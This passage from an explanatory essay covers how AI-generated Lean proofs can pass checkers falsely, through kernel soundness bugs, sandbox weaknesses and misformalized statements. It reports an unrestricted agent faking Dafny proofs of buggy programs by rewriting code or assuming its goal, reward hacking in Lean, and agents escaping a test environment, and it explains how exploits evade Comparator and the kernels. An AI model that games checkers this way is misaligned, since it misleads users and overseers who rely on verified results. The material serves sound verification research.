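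Lean's release notes for 4.32.2 (2026) trace the false proof to the kernel's handling of nested inductive types with phantom parameters. An inductive type is defined by listing the ways to build its elements. In a nested one, the type being defined appears inside another type, as when each node of a tree holds a list of trees. A phantom parameter is one that a type takes but does not use in its contents. The kernel skipped a type check for this combination, so an ill-formed expression could get through.

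*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes long passages from De Moura's postmortem. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a small proof of `False` and reported it. The developers pushed a fix an hour later, and the new release has the same date. De Moura describes the fault as an error in the implementation, not in Lean's logic. Lean's front end would have caught the ill-formed expression, but a metaprogram can bypass the front end and send a definition straight to the kernel. In the DeepSeek case, by contrast, the front end was at fault and the kernel worked correctly.

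Kumar's proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda made the check that the official kernel skipped, but the old version had an unrelated bug and did not verify a type name in one kind of expression. Kumar's proof had an invalid expression of that kind in the place that the official kernel never inspected, so the old nanoda accepted it too. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug separately, and the fix came a week before Gopinathan's report.

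More fixes followed on 10 August. Lean's release notes for 4.33.0 (2026) list twelve changes under kernel soundness, including the two July fixes. Five repair definite soundness bugs, one repairs a possible soundness bug, and the rest add defensive checks or correct other faults. Two of the five definite bugs, Kumar's and one in the treatment of type levels, could let a bad proof past Comparator if Comparator used only the official kernel. One of the defensive changes makes the official kernel check the name in the kind of expression involved in the nanoda bug, so the developers may have used that bug to strengthen the official kernel.

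Version 4.34.0, released on 14 September, fixed three more soundness issues. According to Lean's release notes for 4.34.0 (2026), these were found through adversarial testing with AI. The releases from 22 July to 14 September fixed at least eight soundness bugs in total.

### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

The security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of fault while testing a new code review method with GPT-5.6. Its write-up, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying check marks beside a very short, meaningless proof of the theorem. The fault was in the compiled code for a function that extracts part of a string, not in the kernel.

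The function's logical definition returns the empty string for a piece requested at an extremely distant position, but the compiled code returned the whole string. Ordinary evaluation in Lean therefore proved that the piece was empty, and native evaluation proved that it was not. These results contradict each other, so any theorem can be proved from them.

The proof uses `native_decide`, a tactic that trusts compiled code, so the axiom report lists an extra axiom in addition to the three standard ones. A harness that permits only the standard three would have rejected the proof without any check specific to the bug. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part of the bug about three hours after the bug was reported and repaired the remaining mismatch within five days.

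The string function posed no risk to mathematicians who accept only kernel-checked proofs, but it did to people who run compiled Lean programs. Even with a perfect kernel, the mismatch could make a verified program behave differently from its definition.

### Asking a model for bugs

In the cases with a known history, a person was looking for flaws or reviewing code. Stérin asked for proofs of `False`, and Trail of Bits was testing a review method. Kumar, a co-author of a verified proof checker, publicised his false disproof at the launch of a company that uses that checker. These cases show what models can do with human help, but they are not evidence that a model would exploit a kernel bug when someone asks it for an honest proof.

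It is less clear how the three issues fixed in version 4.34.0 were found. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, say that OpenAI reported them and that an OpenAI agent turned one into two distinct exploits. The term "adversarial testing" suggests a deliberate search, but outsiders cannot tell whether a model came across any of the bugs while trying to earn reward on ordinary proof tasks. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* mentions no known case in which an obscure proof of `False` helped an AI mislead a user, but predicts that such cases will become more likely.

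Training can teach a model to exploit a bug unasked only if the model first produces the exploit. The DeepSeek exploit was easy to find by accident. The Collatz exploit needed a metaprogram that sends an unusual definition directly to the kernel, which a model writing ordinary proofs is very unlikely to produce by accident. A capable agent that can read the kernel's source code might find such an exploit by reasoning, and it might try to if honest attempts kept failing.

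It is unclear how much stronger models contributed to the summer's wave of discoveries. Breitner suggested that models able to find the Collatz bug had just become available, which would explain why the Lean and nanoda bugs were found so close together. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that his model had seen the nanoda report. Publicity probably contributed to the later discoveries too, because a bug in a trusted kernel prompts more people to look for others. Stérin's search and the later ones used different models, but they also differed in method, effort and human guidance, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the model.

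### Keeping untrusted code away from the kernel

Comparator blocks most of what a malicious file can do, so Lean's developers distinguish bugs that it stops from bugs that it does not. Henrik Böving wrote Comparator at the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. In *Does anyone use Comparator?* (December 2025), Rute called it "at best, a beta version" and urged people to test it. One of its first uses was to judge AI proofs in a mathematics competition.

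Comparator compiles the untrusted file in a sandbox and gives only an exported copy of the result to Lean's kernel and, if the user asks, to nanoda. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool compares the theorem's statement and every definition it uses with the trusted versions, and rejects any proof that relies on an axiom outside a permitted list.

The export file is the most important part of this design. Lean normally loads compiled files directly into memory, which a malicious file could exploit. The export contains no code to run, so a metaprogram from the untrusted file cannot act on the kernel. It can only leave behind a bad proof that the kernel might accept. Hulin's bug required a metaprogram in the kernel's own process, so it failed against Comparator. Kumar's bad definition survived the export because the flaw was in how the kernel checked the data.

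Users still have to trust the sandbox. According to Comparator's documentation, the untrusted file must also not have been compiled on the same machine beforehand, because it could have altered the file containing the trusted statement. The recommended command includes a workaround for a known weakness in the sandbox. These conditions are serious when the proposer is a strong agent. In July 2026, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped their test environment through its package registry and, according to Kang and Kim, combined several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A prover with similar skills might find the sandbox easier to attack than the kernel.

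Some tasks also ask the proposer to supply a definition. For example, a challenge may ask for a proposition equivalent to a famous conjecture, where the intended answer is "true" or "false". A proposer can instead answer with the conjecture itself, which makes the equivalence trivial. Comparator accepts this, so its documentation requires an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a task leaves a definition open.

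### Two checkers that each miss one bad proof in a thousand

With nanoda switched on, Comparator accepts a proof only if both kernels do. Users then no longer have to assume that Lean's kernel is correct, only that at least one of the two is. How much this helps depends on how the errors of the two kernels are related. For any two checkers A and B,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed).

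Suppose each checker misses 1 in 1,000 bad proofs. If their errors are independent, A's failure has no bearing on B's, and the two together miss

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000.

If checker B is a copy of checker A in another programming language, with all of A's mistakes, then B misses every bad proof that A misses. Together they still miss 1 in 1,000 bad proofs, the same as A alone.

Partial copying also makes a large difference. Suppose a tenth of A's misses come from mistakes that B shares, and the rest are independent. About 1 in 10,000 bad proofs then gets past both checkers because of the shared mistakes, and independent errors add only about 1 in a million. The pair misses about a tenth as many bad proofs as one checker alone, but about 100 times as many as two independent checkers would.

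In the Collatz case, lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean itself, had the same bug as the official kernel because its treatment of inductive types is a port of the official code. Any proof that exploited this bug to get past the official kernel would also get past lean4lean. Nanoda's code for that part was independent and included the check that the other two lacked.

But the old nanoda still accepted Kumar's proof. The one-in-a-million figure doesn't account for this because it is an average over bad proofs that nobody designed to pass. A proof built to exploit a known flaw in each kernel passes both every time, however rare such proofs are. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a November 2026 article prompted by a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, justifies trust in cross-checking by noting that one kernel is unlikely to contain another's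 bug. But an attacker can also succeed if each kernel has a different bug and one file triggers both.

An attacker cannot always combine bugs in two kernels into one proof that fools both. A proof that exploits one kernel usually contains something malformed, which the second kernel will check and reject. According to Lean's notes for 4.32.2, the Collatz bug was unusually easy to combine with others. The official kernel did not check one part of the proof at all, so an attacker could use that part to exploit the second checker.

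A rough calculation shows how this kind of protection depends on the attacker's ability. Suppose an attacker has the same fixed chance of finding a usable bug in each kernel, the searches are independent, and the bugs can be combined in one file. The table gives the attacker's chance of getting a false proof past every kernel.

| Chance of finding a bug in one kernel | One kernel | Two kernels | Five kernels |
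|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 3% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 59% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

A second kernel cuts the risk by a factor of ten against the weakest attacker, but by only a tenth against an attacker who finds a bug in nine kernels out of ten. Extra kernels therefore help least against the strongest proposers. The table overstates the risk by assuming that bugs always combine, though it also leaves out code copied between kernels, which would raise the risk.

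In slides on Lean's website (2026), de Moura gives another reason for having many kernels: disagreement between them exposes bugs that no single kernel would catch alone. If two independent checkers with the error rate above examine a million bad proofs, each wrongly accepts about 1,000, and the other rejects all but about one of these. Each disagreement reveals a bug in one of the checkers, which developers can then repair, lowering the error rate for later proofs. To encourage this kind of testing, Lean runs a public site called the arena, where anyone can submit a kernel. The slides list several kernels, including the official one in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean.

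The argument works for Kumar's proof if the second kernel is up to date. The repaired nanoda would have rejected the proof that the official kernel accepted, which would have exposed the bug. Lean4lean would have accepted the proof too, and the bug would have gone undetected. As de Moura points out, the proof had to exploit two separate bugs, so independent checking still worked in that sense, but users need current versions of both programs.

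### Kernels with a proof of their own

A more ambitious defence is to prove that the kernel is sound. Mario Carneiro and other members of the Lean community are working on such a proof for lean4lean. They are writing down the rules of Lean's logic and proving, in Lean, that the program follows them. This work is still unfinished. The Collatz bug was in the code for nested inductive types, one of the last areas without a complete formal treatment. Lean4lean had a copy of the faulty code, which the proof did not yet cover.

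This is also somewhat circular, because Lean would check the proof that a Lean kernel is correct. If Lean's current kernel has a bug, it might accept a flawed proof about lean4lean. The worry is small if honest people write the proof, since Kumar's exploit required a strange construction that nobody would write by accident. It is larger if developers leave much of the work to models that might exploit the same kernel.

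Candle, the verified checker that Kumar co-authored, is further along. Its developers used a separate proof assistant to prove its soundness down to the machine code that runs. But Candle checks proofs in higher-order logic, the logic of the proof assistant HOL Light, so it cannot check a Lean file directly. Lean's logic has more features, including the inductive types that caused the trouble in July.

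To get around this difficulty, Breitner is developing lean-inductive-models, a tool that translates Lean's inductive types into simpler ones. A verified kernel for a simpler logic could then check the translated proof. If the kernel checks every translation, a mistake in the translator normally leads to a rejection, but someone must still confirm that the translated theorem means the same as the original.

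### A wager of $256

Two formal-methods specialists disagree about whether people would notice a false proof that got past all this. In 2026 they bet $256 on it, with the loser to pay a charity of the winner's choice. The affirmative side wins if the following happens within a year:

- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes Comparator.
- At least two experienced Lean programmers examine and discuss it on Zulip, the forum that Lean users share.
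- They need at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed, either because of a bug in Lean, broadly understood, or because the formal statement subtly differs from the claim.

Both expect more soundness bugs in Lean and expect AI systems to exploit some of them, but they disagree about whether an exploit can survive two days of expert attention.

The affirmative bettor has used and studied formal methods for about eight years and works in cybersecurity. Developers have strong financial reasons to train models on tasks that a program can check, and Lean is the best-known checker for such training. Reinforcement learning has repeatedly produced models that cheat, and the bettor sees no reason for Lean to be an exception. Models may already have cheated in Lean, if some of the bugs OpenAI reported came from reward hacking. Experience in security is another reason for humility, because attackers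 have broken systems in ways their designers had not imagined, even by exploiting the physics of memory chips.

The bettor on the negative side writes and reviews Lean metaprograms professionally. The same features that let a metaprogram exploit Lean also let experts inspect a suspicious proof in many ways. For example, when Kumar's bad definition is written as ordinary Lean source code, the front end reports an error before it reaches the kernel. A program could repeat this test for every definition in a project. An exploit also has to use distinctive commands somewhere, which makes it easier to find, and any proof that passes Comparator leaves an export file that experts can study without running the attacker's code. Lean has a limited number of places to hide an exploit, and that number does not grow as models improve.

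The second case is persuasive for a short proof but, as this bettor admits, weaker for a very long one, because a small exploit could go unnoticed in a hundred million lines of code. Automatic tests can scan every line, but only for signs that someone has thought to look for. The negative case also barely addresses formal statements that look right but are subtly wrong, although one of those would count for the other side.

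Kumar's proof would have been a poor test of the wager. It passed Comparator, and Gopinathan's report did not come until three days after its publication. But a supposed refutation of a famous conjecture put readers on their guard, and according to the affirmative bettor, everyone who reviewed the proof, including Claude, could tell it was a cheat. A false proof of something experts already believe, or a false lemma deep inside an otherwise correct proof, would arouse less suspicion.

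### Whether fixes leave fewer bugs or harder ones

A successful repair removes one bug, and since searchers tend to find the easy bugs first, those that remain are harder to find on average. Suppose a kernel has ten bugs, and the current model has a 90 percent chance of finding each of the eight easy ones and a 1 percent chance of finding each of the two hard ones. It is almost certain to find at least one. Once the developers have fixed the eight easy bugs, that chance falls to about 2 percent. But the repairs give little protection against a later model with a 50 percent chance of finding each hard bug, because it still has a 75 percent chance of finding at least one.

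This example ignores developers' ability to add checks that block whole classes of bugs, including undiscovered ones, as they did in versions 4.33.0 and 4.34.0. It also ignores the new bugs they can introduce, because each release changes the code. Version 4.33.0 contained 208 changes, though few concerned the kernel. A kernel that stays small and seldom changes is more likely to run out of bugs than one that keeps gaining features.

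The number of reported bugs is a poor guide to how many remain. Eight repairs in two months could mean that searchers have found nearly all the bugs or only a small fraction of them. Overlap between independent searches would be better evidence. If two teams each find ten bugs and eight are the same, a standard estimate of the total is 10 × 10 / 8, or 12.5, and the teams have already found 12. If they share only one, the estimate is 100. But teams that use the same model will tend to find the same easy bugs, so this method can badly underestimate how many hard ones exist. The only known overlap from the summer is the nanoda bug, which both Chen and Kumar found, and Kumar's model may have read Chen's report.

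No amount of searching can establish that the last bug is gone. Kang and Kim point out that one example is enough to prove that an exploit exists, but no finite number of failed attacks can prove that none does, because there are infinitely many possible inputs. They also prove that this limit applies to better proposers, which find more of the existing exploits but still can't show that there are none by failing to find one. Stérin's unsuccessful search in Lean illustrates this. The kernel already had at least one bug when Claude Opus 4.6 found nothing, unless all the bugs that others found that summer had entered the code after March.

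A finished soundness proof for lean4lean would rule out soundness bugs in that program, if the proof is correct and covers the code that runs. Until then, the official kernel's record against one generation of models is limited evidence of how it will perform against the next.

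## Audits of whether the verified statement is the intended one

Even a kernel that has been proved sound cannot detect misformalization, an error in which the formal statement means something different from the informal problem.

### From a small slip to a one-line proof

A sequence has period *p* if moving it along by *p* steps leaves it unchanged. For example, 2, 5, 2, 5, … has the periods 2, 4, 6 and so on. Suppose the task is to prove that the smallest positive period *p* of a sequence divides every other period *q*. Here is a plausible Lean version with a complete proof:

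```
theorem least_period (W : ℕ → ℕ) (p q : ℕ)
    (hpos : 0 < p)
    (hp : ∀ n, W (n + p) = W n)
    (hq : ∀ n, W (n + q) = W n)
    (hmin : ∀ r, r < p → ¬ ∀ n, W (n + r) = W n) :
    p ∣ q :=
  (hmin 0 hpos (fun n => rfl)).elim
```

The hypothesis `hmin` is meant to make *p* the smallest period by ruling out every period *r* below *p*. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and moving a sequence by 0 steps never changes it, so 0 is always a period below *p*. The theorem is therefore vacuous, meaning that it is true only because no sequence can satisfy all its hypotheses. The last line applies `hmin` to 0, gets a contradiction and concludes that *p* divides *q*. The same line would prove any other conclusion, including that *p* does not divide *q*.

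The fix is to rule out only periods between 0 and *p*. A prover then needs a real argument, for instance that the remainder of *q* divided by *p* is also a period and must be 0 because it is smaller than *p*. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found a similar mistake in an early version of CombiBench, where it made the hypotheses contradictory.

Lean's arithmetic can also change the meaning of a statement. Subtraction of natural numbers has to return a natural number, so 2 − 3 = 0. Division by zero returns 0, so 2/0 = 0. No real number has a reciprocal of 0, yet Lean accepts this theorem:

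```
theorem reciprocal_zero : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

Omitting part of the conclusion makes a statement weaker than intended and easier to prove, while omitting a hypothesis makes it stronger, and it may then be false. Deciding whether a missing hypothesis matters takes mathematical judgement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite a linear algebra exercise that lost the condition that a vector space is finite-dimensional, which they call essential. But the result holds in every vector space given the axiom of choice, which Lean's standard axioms include.

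Sometimes the informal problem is already wrong. A problem in ProverBench, another of the benchmarks they audited, gives the solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. The correct formula is u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. For example, the solution x = 1, y = 4 gives u = 2, but 1 + 2√3 is not a power of 2 + √3. The Lean version repeats the error and omits the definition of u.

### What the benchmark audit counted

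Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over 10,318 problems in 13 versions of five benchmarks. A checker looks for a risky pattern, such as a division, and then tries to prove that the risk cannot arise, for example because the denominator is never zero. If the proof fails, it reports a finding. The checkers reported 4,833 findings, of which 398 (399 in one passage of the paper) were serious faults confirmed by a machine-checked certificate, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other.

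That comes to 47 findings per 100 problems, but it doesn't mean 47 percent of the problems are faulty. Seven of the 13 versions are of the same benchmark, miniF2F, so one fault can count several times. A single statement can also trigger several checkers. Many findings are false alarms, because the checker did not detect a condition that rules out the risk. On ProverBench, a language model filtered out about a third of the findings without removing any confirmed fault.

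The number of certified issues isn't an error rate either. ProverBench alone has 199 findings for unsound axioms, which seem to make up half of the 398. The checkers also miss any fault that leaves no telltale pattern, as can happen when a statement omits half of the problem.

To find such omissions, the researchers asked language models to compare formal and informal statements on 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 found 91 percent of the labelled errors, but only 24 percent of its alarms were correct. It can reduce how much people need to read, but it cannot replace human review.

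### Why corrections move scores both ways

Faulty statements can lower a prover's score or raise it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 problems with certified faults that made them unprovable, and corrected them by hand. DeepSeek's 7B prover solved none of the originals and 3 of the corrected versions, while Kimina-Prover went from 0 to 2. The effect was the opposite on ProofNet, where some statements were weaker than the original problems. The provers they tested had lower pass rates on ProofNet#, a corrected edition that repairs such statements.

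Impossible statements lower a prover's score and trivial ones raise it, so the two effects can hide each other. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 problems, 80 statements are faithful, 10 are impossible and 10 are trivial. A prover that can solve 60 percent of faithful problems solves 48 of the 80, plus all 10 trivial ones. Its score of 58 is close to the 60 it would get if every statement were faithful, even though a fifth of them are wrong.

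### Four checks on published proofs

*ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) combines four checks into one score. It inspects the axioms behind a proof, looks for banned tactics, searches for counterexamples by testing the negation of the statement, and scores how closely the formal statement matches the informal one.

The audit covered 635 published miniF2F proofs. All 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed the axiom check under the strictest rules. Of the 197 from Kimina-Prover, 186 passed and the other eleven used `native_decide`. GasStationManager had also found eleven such solutions, so these are probably the same ones. DeepSeek's 438 matches its corrected total of 221 validation and 217 test problems, which suggests that the release no longer included the bad `apply?` proof.

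The match between statements was much worse. The fourth check flagged 15.2 percent of DeepSeek's test problems as misaligned, which would be 33 of 217. That is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate experts found by hand in another study. But the check compares numerical representations of the two texts, which may barely differ when one text says "less than" and the other says "at most". The check could therefore flag the wrong problems even if the total is right.

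The team could not audit Goedel-Prover-V2 because its published miniF2F "proofs" were the original problem statements with `sorry` in place of each proof.

### Programs verified against the agent's own specification

A benchmark supplies the statement to be verified, but someone who reports a software bug rarely supplies a formal specification. If the coding agent writes the specification, the proposer controls part of the checker. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Claude Opus 4.8 on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

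Ma and colleagues call a specification faithful if it covers all the behaviour that the task requires. In one task, a plotting library cuts off part of a histogram and must be repaired. The correct specification requires a box that contains every point and has a point on each side. If it required only that the box contain every point, a program could pass by returning an enormous box. A specification could also describe the box correctly but omit a second function that needs the same repair.

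In one experiment, an agent saw the bug report and the code, and had to write a specification and a program that verifies against it. Three language models then tried to show that the specification was wrong or incomplete. By majority vote, they rejected 193 of 500 specifications in Lean, 200 in Velvet (a verifier built on Lean) and 270 in Nagini (a verifier for Python), an average of 44 percent. Lack of faithfulness was by far the most common fault, at 42.5 percent. Only about 4 percent of the specifications allowed a buggy version of a function they covered, so an engineer who checked only that the specification rejects the old, buggy code would miss most of the faults.

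Writing its own specification did not help the agent either. It solved 85.0 percent of the tasks without a specification and 83.8 to 85.6 percent with one it had written, depending on the verifier. When the researchers supplied a correct specification, it solved 94.0 to 96.2 percent. Part of this gain came from learning which functions to change, but the specification added 6.9 points beyond that.

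The reviewers also rejected 92.3 percent of the specifications behind patches that failed the benchmark's tests, and 50.5 percent of those behind patches that passed. A patch can be correct even if its specification is poor, but the proof then adds little assurance. Since the reviewers were language models, these percentages are estimates.

### Five proofs of buggy programs

Testing a system on programs known to be wrong counts false acceptances more directly. Lahiri (2026), in *Neuro-Formal Verification*, collected 103 correct Python programs and 103 buggy ones, each with a property that the program should have. An agent translates each program and its property into Dafny, and Dafny checks the proof. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the agent, the system accepted 72 of the correct programs and 5 of the buggy ones.

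Dafny's reasoning was valid in all five cases. In three, the translation excluded the inputs that trigger the bug. One program counts how deeply parentheses are nested and fails on empty strings and stray spaces, but the agent had added a condition that forbids both. The other two fail on lists with decimal fractions, but the agent had declared the inputs as lists of integers.

The fourth program should return the largest element of a list but returns that number plus 1. The agent had to define Python's `max` function in Dafny, and it copied the loop from the buggy program, including the extra 1, so the specification matched the program. The fifth proof was correct, because the program fails only on negative numbers, which its description excludes. The label was wrong, so four of the five were false acceptances.

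Lahiri's system fixes the allowed inputs and library definitions before the agent sees the property, and it prevents the agent from changing the translated program while searching for a proof. To test whether these restrictions matter, Lahiri also ran an agent without them, which only had to produce something Dafny would verify. This agent "proved" 98 percent of the correct programs and 98 percent of the buggy ones. In 57 percent of the false proofs, it had rewritten the code. In 35 percent, it had restated the property using its own helper functions, and in 8 percent it had assumed what it needed. Dafny was the same in both set-ups, but without the restrictions its acceptance gave no information about whether the Python program was correct.

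### Navier–Stokes and the paper that Lean did not check

The Navier–Stokes equations describe fluid flow. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar problems is to determine whether they can break down, so that the flow becomes infinitely fast at some point. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that they can, if a smooth external force drives the fluid. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), about ten thousand agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. OpenAI released a paper and the Lean code.

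Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they don't match. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function by the first *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, the source. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs the first *m* + 5.

The difference comes from the proofs. Both split the source into waves, each with a frequency *k*. If m + 4 derivatives are bounded, the size of the waves falls at least as fast as |k|^−(m+4). Solving the equation raises the exponent by 1 and taking *m* derivatives raises it by *m*, which leaves |k|^−3. In two dimensions, the number of frequencies of size about *r* grows in proportion to *r*, so the total behaves like the sum of r × r^−3 = 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof uses |k|^−4 instead, so it needs one more derivative and establishes a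 weaker result. In a second case, a bound on the pressure, the Lean proof uses different inequalities and its bound contains an extra quantity.

Bastounis and colleagues make no claim that the paper's proof is wrong. Their point is that Lean did not check it, and they illustrate this with a much simpler theorem, that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for x ≥ −1.

They wrote a false proof that factors the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean correctly accepted that proof, but anyone who took this as confirmation of the written argument would have been misled. An agent that revises its Lean code until it compiles has no reason to stay close to the paper, and if the paper contains an error, the agent has to depart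 from it to succeed.

The team found the mismatch after two weeks of detailed checking, and OpenAI has confirmed it, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two distinct proofs. The code may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it doesn't validate the 166-page paper. Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) said they believe the paper is correct but find it very hard to learn from.

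Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This worst-case result is a reason to doubt that a program could ever certify every translation of a long paper, but a mathematician can still check one short theorem.

The official Navier-Stokes problem also differs from the question that most experts care about. Howlett (2026) explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the Clay Institute's official wording from 2000 includes an option that allows an external force. Most specialists had wanted to know what happens without one. Three mathematicians have since proved that OpenAI's method cannot answer that question. A perfect formalization of the official problem would have left this loophole open, because it was in the original wording.

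### The Riemann hypothesis and a statement fixed in advance

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers, is zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers with real part 1/2. Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean and no readable proof. The Hindustan Times article *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* pointed out that Lean cannot confirm that the theorem at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis.

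Here, however, it was fairly easy to check that the verified statement was the intended one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Because other people wrote that statement before the proof existed, Alpöge and Claude could not have shaped it to suit their argument. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matches it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

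Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint statement in which the Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative certify that both the theorem statement and its proof are correct. The groups issued it a day after the announcement, having used several kernels, two of which had their own soundness proofs.

A definition could still contain an error, since the short statement depends on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. One test is to use the new theorem to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. If the Lean version were too weak, such a proof should fail. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), a mathematician named Sutherland ran such tests and found that the proof uses only the three standard axioms.

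The Riemann proof is far longer than the Navier–Stokes paper, but the claim Lean had to support was much easier to inspect. The proof's 17 million lines came with no written argument, so nobody had to compare the two, and the certificate establishes that the hypothesis is true without explaining why. As of early December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award its prize.

### Accidental and deliberate use of a flaw

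A prover that receives only a formal statement cannot detect that the statement differs from the original problem, so when a checker accepts its proof, the result is a false acceptance but not evidence of cheating. If the prover proves the vacuous theorem about periods in one line, for example, it has proved exactly the statement it received. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe such a case among the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. An AI system called Aristotle proved a weaker version of Problem 124 than Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed the error until the proof turned out to be trivial.

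Lahiri's copied `max` function was probably an accident too, because the agent wrote the definition before it could see the property. The unrestricted agent is harder to judge. It could see the original program and property, and it changed them until the proof worked. One would expect this from deliberate cheating, but a careless translator under pressure to produce a proof might do the same, and the counts cannot distinguish the two.

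A researcher could test whether a model uses a flawed formal statement by accident or deliberately by giving it the statement with and without the informal problem, along with a way to report a mismatch. If the model reports the mismatch once it sees the informal problem, it was using the flaw by accident. If its reasoning describes the mismatch and it submits the proof anyway, the use is deliberate. Both cases call for better review of statements, and deliberate use also calls for different rewards.

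### Whether a stronger prover makes the gap worse

A stronger prover can prove more of both the flawed and the faithful statements. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 statements, 900 are faithful, 60 are weaker than intended and 40 are false.

| Prover | Faithful statements proved | Weakened statements proved | Wrong share of accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 270 | 36 | 11.8% |
| Strong | 810 | 57 | 6.6% |
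| Perfect | 900 | 60 | 6.3% |

The number of false acceptances rises, but their share falls, because the weakened statements are easier and the weak prover can already prove many of them. Even a perfect prover cannot bring the share below 6.3 percent, since this minimum depends only on the statements.

For open problems, a weaker prover can have a larger share of accepted proofs that establish the wrong statement. Suppose 5 of 100 famous conjectures have a weakened formal version, and a prover is just good enough to prove only those five. All of its accepted proofs then establish the wrong statement. For a much better prover that also settles 45 of the real conjectures, the share is 10 percent. The first machine proof of a famous conjecture therefore deserves a close look at the formal statement, especially if the proof is short.

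Lahiri compared four models using the same prompts and restrictions, and reported some figures for the case where the proposer writes the formal version itself.

| Model | Correct programs proved | Buggy programs proved | Wrong share of proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72 | 5 | 6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 56 | 38 | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 12 | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 | 2 | 15% |

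The most successful model had the lowest wrong share, but the second most successful had by far the highest. Haiku proved so little that it had few chances to go wrong. Four models from two developers are too few to establish a trend. The restrictions also blocked the methods the unrestricted agent had used to prove nearly everything.

Stronger provers can also help repair statements. A prover that also attempts the negation of each statement can expose the false ones. If it proves both a statement and its negation, the hypotheses contradict each other, as in the example about periods. The work on the Erdős problems revealed missing hypotheses and a condition on the wrong variable, in addition to the weakened Problem 124.

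But no proof or refutation can reveal that a true, non-vacuous statement is weaker than its author intended. Someone has to compare the statement with the original problem, and language models are still unreliable at this.
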